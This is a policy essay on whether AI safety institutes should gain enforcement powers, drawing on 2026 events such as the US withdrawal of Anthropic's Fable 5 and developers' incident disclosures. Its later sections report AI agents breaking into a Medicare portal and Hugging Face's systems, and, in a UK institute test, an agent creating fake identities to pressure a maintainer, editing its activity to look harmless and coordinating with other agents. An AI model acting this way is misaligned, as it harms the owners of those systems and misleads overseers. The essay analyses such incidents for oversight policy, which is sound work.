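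The best-documented changes are to safeguards, like those Anthropic made in 2025 in response to government testers' findings. Such testing can involve a lot of work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch on 9 June 2026. They were looking for "jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

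Anthropic did not say which group found which flaws, or what it changed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell how much the UK institute contributed. A count of vulnerabilities, such as the dozens credited to the UK institute, does not show this either, because twenty trivial flaws may matter less than one serious one. It would be more useful to know how serious each flaw was, whether the developer already knew about it, and whether the fix withstood a second attack. Institutes could publish this in general terms without explaining how to carry out the attacks.

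No developer or institute appears to have reported postponing or cancelling a launch on an institute's advice. Defenders of advisory status can reply that a developer need not postpone a launch if it can fix the flaw in time, and that a company might delay a model privately without explaining why. The UK institute also disclaims responsibility for release decisions, so it may never have asked for a delay. Still, the known successes of advice are mostly repairs that were manageable for developers, so it is unclear whether they would follow more demanding advice.

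### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic also had to withdraw Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that it had given to a small group of organisations for cyber defence.

The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

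An official told Axios that the administration first spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success. But a source at the company said officials called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat.

That afternoon Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

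This probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic showed it to her. But the government has not published any evidence against the conclusion.

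Officials also objected to Anthropic's behavior. One source told Axios that the government would never have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* made a similar complaint.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.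 By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

This is probably the closest thing to a real test of whether advice is enough. A government told Anthropic that its model was dangerous and asked for its withdrawal, but Anthropic disagreed and kept the model available until a legal order arrived. Supporters of enforcement can cite this as a clear example of advice failing. But Anthropic was probably right about the danger, so the case also supports defenders of advisory status, who fear that a government could block a model before measuring the risk properly. The test was also limited because, by Anthropic's account, officials gave it only verbal evidence, and a company might take a written finding from experienced testers more seriously.

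### GPT-5.6 and the lists of approved customers

Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of government-approved partners. The reason was the model's advanced capabilities, according to a source cited in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). This time a request was enough. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026).

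OpenAI complied but said publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that neither company liked the case-by-case approach.

The government then influenced who could use restricted models from both companies. Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos models to defenders, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. By mid-July both lists needed government approval, according to CNBC's sources, as summarised by Constantin. The White House said participation was "voluntary". In September it relied on the same kind of request when it wanted to keep new models from the UK institute.

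OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence for the advisory side because the company had just watched the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best models in an afternoon, and had good reason to think it could be next. One person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not dare to defy the White House. OpenAI may still have complied at least partly because it found the government's concerns persuasive.

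### The voluntary arrangements

While restricting individual models, the administration was building a formally voluntary system. The table shows its main parts in order.

| Date in 2026 | Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Stated penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Give the government early access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days | None |
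| 3 August | Testing framework announced | Submit models to cyber tests | Unknown, because the text is unpublished |
| 29 September | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Adopt internal controls, independent audits and review by a board committee | None |
| 9 October | Demand for incident reports | Disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm | None |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the September commitments | Hire an auditor and form a safety team by 31 December, among other steps | None |

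President Trump's executive order does not appear to rule out what the Commerce Department did ten days later. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but that clause covers only that section. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, also preserves any authority that agencies already have by law, including the power to control exports. Another clause prevents companies from using the order to claim rights against the government in court. A developer could therefore comply fully with the order and still face a licence requirement.

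A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the launch of Fable 5 and that the government had not objected. Anthropic had also completed testing with the government before the release, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials still complained that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order. The order was a week old when the model came out, and officials had until August to design the framework it called for. Fox Business's sources say the government had made clear that this launch would be the first test case, but it is hard to see how a company could know what passing required.

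The unpublished August framework has not cleared this up. When the White House announced it, an official said talks about next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The government did not disclose the measures it would use or when testing would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). There are good reasons to keep some cyber tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to the rules about who decides, how long a review takes or what happens if the company disagrees.

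The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from AI developers, check the assessments so that someone outside the agency could catch its mistakes. The government would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access.

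The September accord deals with how companies run themselves. The six signers agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their safety staff enough authority, and accept outside assessment. Trump called the commitments "morally binding," but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce them. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to understand such complex models, even though the accord relies on outside auditors.

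The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must also announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. By that second date, it should "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish. Outside auditors could be an improvement if they get deep access and publish what they find, but a company that hires its own auditor can replace it with a more lenient one.

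The October demand had the toughest language. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, the president's AI task force said that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any company. But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the task force did not explain what would happen to a company that did not report. The task force cited no law that created the duty. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, but the demand also covered companies that had not signed one. Even if every company obeys, the demand only gives the government more information, and somebody still has to decide what to do about a dangerous model.

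### Anthropic's own pause

Developers can also stop their own releases. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

This decision is much more expensive than repairing a safeguard, and it is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety without an order. But it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's competitors would do, and Anthropic will also decide when its filters are good enough to resume. If a rival releases a more capable model in the meantime, Anthropic will face considerable pressure to resume early. An institute could help without any new powers by testing the improved filters and publishing whether they meet a standard that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic could still ignore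 a bad result, but the public would know that it had done so.

The pause also makes it harder to judge what institutes achieve. Anthropic may have learned how weak its filters were from years of outside testing, in which case the institutes deserve some of the credit. Or it may have learned this from its own researchers or from the events of the summer.

### Did the US centre's findings drive any of this?

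Of the institutes, the US centre could most easily have influenced these decisions, since it belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5. In July a congressional committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, whether his bureau had done its own analysis before Lutnick sent the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the centre as the part of the department that does such assessments. He also denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had evaluated the risks itself.

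Taken at face value, this suggests that the order was based on the centre's work, but the timing makes a thorough assessment unlikely. Amazon called on Thursday evening, and Anthropic had the letter by 5.21 p.m. on Friday. The testers could have reproduced one technique in that time, but they would have struggled to compare it with what other models could do, and that comparison was the main point in dispute. The centre may have already understood Fable 5 well, because American government testers had examined its safeguards before launch. If so, that knowledge had not led anyone in government to object.

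The centre's influence is clearer in the model's return. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the centre reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". In the part of his announcement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick credited the export bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks" (the danger that the models would reach the wrong people) and did not mention the centre.

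If Anthropic's account is right, the centre thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the ban. The Commerce Department may have acted before the centre finished its tests, or it may have known the centre's opinion and worried about something else. The centre could settle this by publishing the date and conclusion of its first assessment. Its findings probably helped to bring a model back, but there is no public evidence that they stopped one.

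The other American decisions offer even less evidence of the centre's influence. Press accounts of the GPT-5.6 request do not mention the centre. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models to cover. The companies will hire their own auditors under the accord. The October demand followed Anthropic's own disclosure.

The centre may still gain from a restriction it did not impose. After the withdrawal, Anthropic promised American government testers expanded early access to its most capable models, a large amount of computing power, and staff to work alongside them. It described these promises partly as a continuation of earlier work, so they cannot all have resulted from the order, but the timing suggests that the order helped.

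### Can informal pressure replace a law?

White House pressure has the advantage of speed. Anthropic's models went offline about a day after Amazon's call, and OpenAI limited its launch without a formal order. Congress could not have passed a bill in that time. Officials can also correct a mistake quickly, as they did when Fable 5 came back within three weeks. A company that challenged a regulator's decision in court might wait much longer.

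Although the American system is called informal, it relies partly on legal powers. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary path. The government only made a request of OpenAI, but it had just threatened a competitor with criminal penalties. The Commerce Department's export powers backed up the voluntary system, although Congress had not designed them for that purpose.

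This makes the American example hard for other countries to copy. A British minister who asked Anthropic or OpenAI to limit a release would have much less to threaten them with.

Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping a dangerous release at home. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls them a "blunt tool" designed for things that cross borders, whereas a model like Fable 5 stays on American servers and foreign customers use it remotely. It is unsettled whether giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. The controls also restrict only foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so a developer that checked users' nationality could have kept selling the model to Americans, including criminals. Reddie notes that models with published weights have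 so far not faced such restrictions, although they are the hardest to control after release.

The lack of clear public criteria is another weakness. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the government had not published the order against Anthropic, its reasons or its legal basis. The closest thing to a public standard was an unnamed official's remark to Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. A developer planning a launch needs to know how the government measures that level and whether strong safeguards can make up for strong capabilities.

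Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a partial answer, a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would score four things:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- how easily other people could discover it

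On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique unlocked only one kind of behaviour. A shared scale would have given the company and the government something specific to argue about on 12 June, but it would not have settled who had the final say. A scale written by developers may also be lenient towards them.

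A company that disagrees with the government has no clear route of appeal either. Lutnick used what the Commerce Department calls an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Representative Liccardo's office had raised a related concern a month earlier in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which describes the restriction as a significant new use of export powers with consequences for the whole industry.

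Without rules, personal relations matter too much. Axios's sources partly blamed the withdrawal on Anthropic's inability to communicate with the administration. A company's relations with the White House might affect whether it gets a week to fix the same flaw before withdrawing its model, and how soon it gets the model back. This also makes it hard for the public to tell whether an intervention was about safety.

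The pressure also may not last. Lutnick imposed the controls with one letter and withdrew them 18 days later, and a future president could abandon the practice without asking Congress. A government that wanted the companies' investment or political support could also stop pressing them. The accord has a similar weakness, since nobody has announced a penalty for a company that leaves it.

Both companies the government restricted have asked for something more predictable. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic added that the rules should be in "strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI asked only for a more sustainable process. Anthropic may expect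 to comply with such a law more easily than its rivals, but its position still weakens the claim that developers will only work with a government that cannot compel them. Kessler disagreed with the companies and their supporters in Congress, saying he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

A law could work quickly if it let the government suspend a release immediately for two weeks, required written reasons for the company, and ended the suspension unless the testers confirmed the danger. An invented example shows why the testers' check matters. Suppose that 5 of every 100 launches are dangerous, and that early warnings lead the government to suspend 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. It would suspend 4 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so most suspensions would be mistakes. If the testers then judged 90 per cent of the suspended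 models correctly, about 17 of the harmless models would be back on the market within two weeks, while between 3 and 4 of the dangerous ones would stay off it.

Such a law would give an institute a lot of influence over releases but no power to block them. A minister or regulator would impose the suspension, and whether it continued would depend on the institute's findings. In June, Fable 5 would still have gone offline on the Friday night. But if the US centre really did consider the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, the model could have returned as soon as the centre reported, without Anthropic needing to negotiate with the Commerce Secretary.

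## Would legal powers make developers less open?

To suspend a release, a government needs testers who know what is wrong with the model, and testers learn much of this from the developer. People who want the institutes to stay advisory expect developers to volunteer less information once a regulator can use it to delay a launch. The result of the earlier calculation depended on how much less developers would share.

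The EU is the closest test in AI. Developers that signed a code of practice there agreed to report serious incidents, but the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. So most of the useful evidence comes from older industries and from how AI developers behaved in 2026, when few laws required them to report anything.

### When does a developer gain by owning up?

Suppose a developer knows about a flaw and is deciding whether to tell a government body. If it does, it gets help with the repair, worth *b*. It also runs a risk *p* that the body will use the information against it, at a cost *c*, such as a delayed launch. If it keeps quiet, there is a chance *q* that the body will find out anyway and impose a penalty *d* for concealment. The developer does better by sharing the flaw if:

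*b* + *q* × *d* > *p* × *c*

The table uses invented numbers, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 10. The regulators act on 30 per cent of what they hear (*p* = 0.3), and the advisory body acts on none of it.

| Who is asking | Benefit of sharing, including any penalty avoided | Expected cost of sharing | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | 2 | 0 | Shares |
| Regulator that cannot detect concealment | 2 | 3 | Conceals |
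| Regulator that detects concealment one time in five (*q* = 0.2) and then imposes a penalty of 20 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 | Shares |

In this example, enforcement powers stop the developer from disclosing flaws only if the regulator rarely finds hidden ones itself. With a penalty of 20, the regulator would need to uncover slightly more than one hidden flaw in twenty to keep the developer disclosing.

Developers have more reason to conceal serious flaws. If admitting a flaw could cost the developer 40 instead of 10, because the repair would take months, the expected cost of sharing rises to 12 and the developer conceals it from both regulators. The penalty for concealment would have to rise from 20 to more than 50 to change that. A law that sets the same modest fine for all concealment might therefore lead developers to report many minor flaws but conceal the worst ones.

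The zero for the advisory body is too low, though, because whatever a developer tells an adviser may leak or turn up later in a lawsuit. If there is a one in four chance of either, at the same cost of 10, the expected cost is 2.5 and the developer keeps quiet even though the adviser cannot punish it.

The formula also covers only the flaws a developer knows about. A company that has to report every flaw it finds has some reason to search less thoroughly.

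### Evidence from factories, power stations and aircraft

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* that regulators should use both persuasion and punishment. They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a licence at the top. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up if the company won't cooperate, and comes back down when it does. They thought companies would resent a regulator that began with penalties, but that it still needed the power to impose them because companies would otherwise take advantage of it.

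This approach suits frontier AI in one respect, because a regulator would deal with the same few companies at every launch and each side would remember how the other had behaved. But the regulator would need the pyramid's intermediate penalties. If it could only ban a model, it would rarely dare to do so over a late report or a missing document, and developers would know that.

The American chemical industry tried persuasion alone with Responsible Care, a programme it set up in 1989 after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged every chemical company's reputation. Members adopted more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and outside checks were not required. A board member of the industry's trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association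 could expel a member for persistent failure but had never done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

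They also describe how a programme like this can hide information. If every member displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one, and the careless one gets some protection from lawsuits and protesters. The AI accord of September 2026 carries a similar risk, although it provides for outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in those years. Six famous AI companies will also be easier to tell apart than the 160 chemical companies that belonged by 1996. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that one company's failure often harms the whole industry, which gives the careful companies a reason to press the others but also tempts each company to leave the effort to its rivals.

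Nuclear power is a better comparison, because it has few operators and an accident could be catastrophic. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and advises them. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Operators continued to admit the institute's inspectors, and all of them are still members. This gives some support to the idea that an AI institute could advise developers, and alert a regulator as a last resort, without losing their cooperation. However, a nuclear operator that left the institute would still face government inspectors, while a developer that stopped cooperating with the UK's AI institute would face no inspectors at all.

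Research on American air pollution separates the effects of monitoring from those of threats. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's plain-language account of the research, describes regulators' "watchful eyes" as mattering more than their "shaking fists". Facilities with poor records were much less likely to keep the promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace enforcement.

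The finding about threats gives some support to keeping institutes advisory. But the inspectors who did the monitoring in this study had a legal right to enter, which the UK institute does not have. A power to demand testing would give it that right. A power to block a release would be closer to the threats in the study.

More direct evidence on candour comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities that expected frequent inspections were more likely to report themselves. Companies may still have left their most serious violations unreported, because even a reduced penalty for a serious violation can be worse than a small chance of getting caught.

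Companies that came forward were not all equally reliable afterwards. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average. They found clear improvement among facilities with clean records, but no evidence of it among those with bad records. So a regulator would be unwise to relax scrutiny of a developer just because the developer has started reporting its own mistakes.

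Many American states protected companies that audited themselves. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003. Limited immunity from penalties, and rules that kept audits confidential, tended to reduce pollution by encouraging companies to look for problems. Sweeping immunity increased pollution because companies had less reason to prevent it. An AI law could similarly waive the fine for a flaw that a developer reports promptly, while keeping the power to delay the model until the flaw is fixed.

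All of this research concerns pollution, which is easier to inspect than an AI model. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions without the owner's help, but has to ask the developer for records of what a model did inside the company. The studies support enforcement backed by real access, and a law that created penalties without access might well leave a regulator in the situation described in the second row of the table.

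American aviation found another solution by having one agency receive reports and another enforce the rules. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, invited them to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish pilots, except when they involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns about an unintentional violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually escape the penalty.

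The scheme supports the case for keeping testers and regulators apart, but it would probably get fewer reports if the FAA could not impose penalties, because people would then not need protection from them.

NASA's reporting scheme would be hard to copy for AI companies. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a report about a new frontier model would point to one of a handful of developers even if it named no one. The scheme might work better for the companies' employees. An engineer who had seen a worrying result could report it confidentially to an institute, which would then know what to ask her employer about. That would raise *q* without any new power to search.

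### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website is the clearest case of slow disclosure. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

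Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at an inbox that collects security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

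The Australian government waited 84 days to learn of the breach. For up to 55 of those days OpenAI had not documented it, and for the other 29 OpenAI had documented it but not told the government. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then provide a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

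This counts against the claim that developers confide in a body that cannot punish them, because Australia had an AI safety institute and OpenAI did not go to it first. But the case is only a partial test, because the company was admitting a break-in to its victim, which is much harder than showing testers an unfinished model. The evidence also does not show that OpenAI meant to hide anything. It may have treated the breach as a routine software vulnerability, which would explain why it chose that inbox.

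Anthropic took longer to notice that its model had submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's website, but less time to report them. The model submitted one in May and 19 in August. The company discovered the applications in late September and contacted the department on 8 October, according to Curi and colleagues. The department had not processed any of them.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company or tester knew | When it told those affected or the public |
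|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's model on the visa website | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| The UK institute's cyber test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

A legal duty to report would have shortened some of these delays. Britain already requires organisations to report most serious breaches of personal data within 72 hours of learning of them. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to write to the Australians by about 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not shorten the weeks or months before discovery, and at worst it discourages companies from looking. A law would also need to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records that an inspector could check.

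Even a willing company may find it difficult to improve its monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in September that companies run too many agents too quickly for people to supervise, so other AI systems now do much of the monitoring (Johnson).

There may be more incidents that outsiders have not heard about. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that companies may not report everything they find, and cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and OpenAI seems to have known this for months before disclosing it.

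### Why some disclosures were fast and detailed

The same companies have also been surprisingly open. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal cyber tests. It then gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, six days of access to information about the attack. The three researchers published a 91-page report. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to reveal so much.

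On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a faulty set-up had connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate. Their agreement covered records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

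The UK institute was even franker about its July accident, publishing an account a week after it discovered the problem. It had tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. Ten runs went out of bounds. Nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of that model's 43 runs, and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

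In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

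AISI blamed itself for part of this. Some of the agents' instructions were wrong and implied that the task had no legitimate solution, although agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

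It then searched about 40,000 records of old tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and planned an independent review by METR. On 23 October the AI Security Institute published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Anthropic's public response was friendly. It said the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely, and that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)).

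This is good evidence that an advisory institute can publish embarrassing findings about itself and two developers without either developer immediately cutting ties. A regulator might have found it harder, because developers facing fines could have quoted its admissions in court to challenge its other tests. The case is weaker evidence that developers are candid with advisers, because the institute discovered the incident in its own test and did not need either company to disclose it.

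Outsiders had also seen some of it already. The agent had left its code and messages on GitHub, a public website for software projects, so the institute could hardly have kept the affair secret for long. In the Medicare case, the Australian government apparently did not know about the breach until OpenAI's email arrived. Companies may disclose sooner when they expect others to find out, as factories do when they expect an inspection. A few cases from one summer cannot establish that, however.

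One company's disclosure can also prompt others, because staying silent looks worse once rivals have disclosed. Investigating one incident can uncover more to disclose. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to review its agents' earlier activity, which is how it found the Medicare breach.

On the other hand, OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face breach brought it political and legal trouble. Senators from both parties demanded information from the company in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). On 29 September a campaign group sued it under California's law on computer access, seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley arguing that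 companies should have to pay for the damage their systems cause.

Disclosure therefore hurt OpenAI without any action by a regulator. This weakens the argument that companies can safely be open with an adviser but not with a regulator, since their lawyers have reason to worry in either case. A well-designed law could make disclosure safer than it is now, for example by limiting how far plaintiffs can use a company's report against it if the company made the report promptly. The research on self-auditing suggests keeping any such protection narrow, so that the company remains liable for the harm it reports.

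### Confidentiality as the price of access

A developer can be open with testers and still withhold information from the public. Painter told the Senate that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But non-disclosure agreements sometimes prevent METR from providing that information, although Johnson reports that its researchers may publish some findings from the Hugging Face investigation, including any that concern catastrophic risks to humanity.

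Some secrecy is reasonable because testers see trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, and a developer that expected these to become public would let in fewer testers. The exception to confidentiality for catastrophic risks also covers the findings the public most needs. But somebody has to decide whether a finding is catastrophic, and a pattern of smaller failures may be an early warning of something worse. If testers at three companies each see a similar minor failure and none can mention it, nobody learns that it is common.

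Developers also choose which outside assessors get access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about how independent such evaluators are. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even about things it is free to publish.

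Giving outside evaluators more access would not by itself ensure useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to get such results once companies have let evaluators in. Readers cannot tell whether a favorable report is complete unless they know what the testers asked to see, what the company refused and what it removed from the report. Testers could disclose all three without revealing any secrets.

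A government institute is in a better position than a private assessor because it doesn't depend on developers for income, but it still depends on them for access, so it has some of the same reasons to be tactful. Parliament could partly solve this by overriding any confidentiality agreement that stops a tester from warning the government, or the victims of an incident, about a serious danger. Trade secrets would stay protected, and the public might learn no more than it does now, but the warning would reach someone who could act on it. Developers who disliked the rule could admit fewer testers, so the rule would work best alongside a legal right of access.

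## Would legal powers cost technical skill and speed?

A legal right of access helps only if testers have the skill to use it. People who want AI safety institutes to stay advisory fear that enforcement powers would deter good researchers and slow the rest down with procedure. The EU AI Office is the best place to look for these effects, because it combines technical evaluation with enforcement. It has fewer technical staff than the UK institute, and it has moved slowly since its powers began. Money and hiring rules probably explain most of the staffing gap, but it is harder to rule out enforcement powers as a cause of the slowness.

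### Staff, money and published work

| | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 in August 2025 | More than 140 in 2026 |
| Technical staff | About 90 in August 2025, more than 100 since | Most of the 40 or so people in its AI safety unit |
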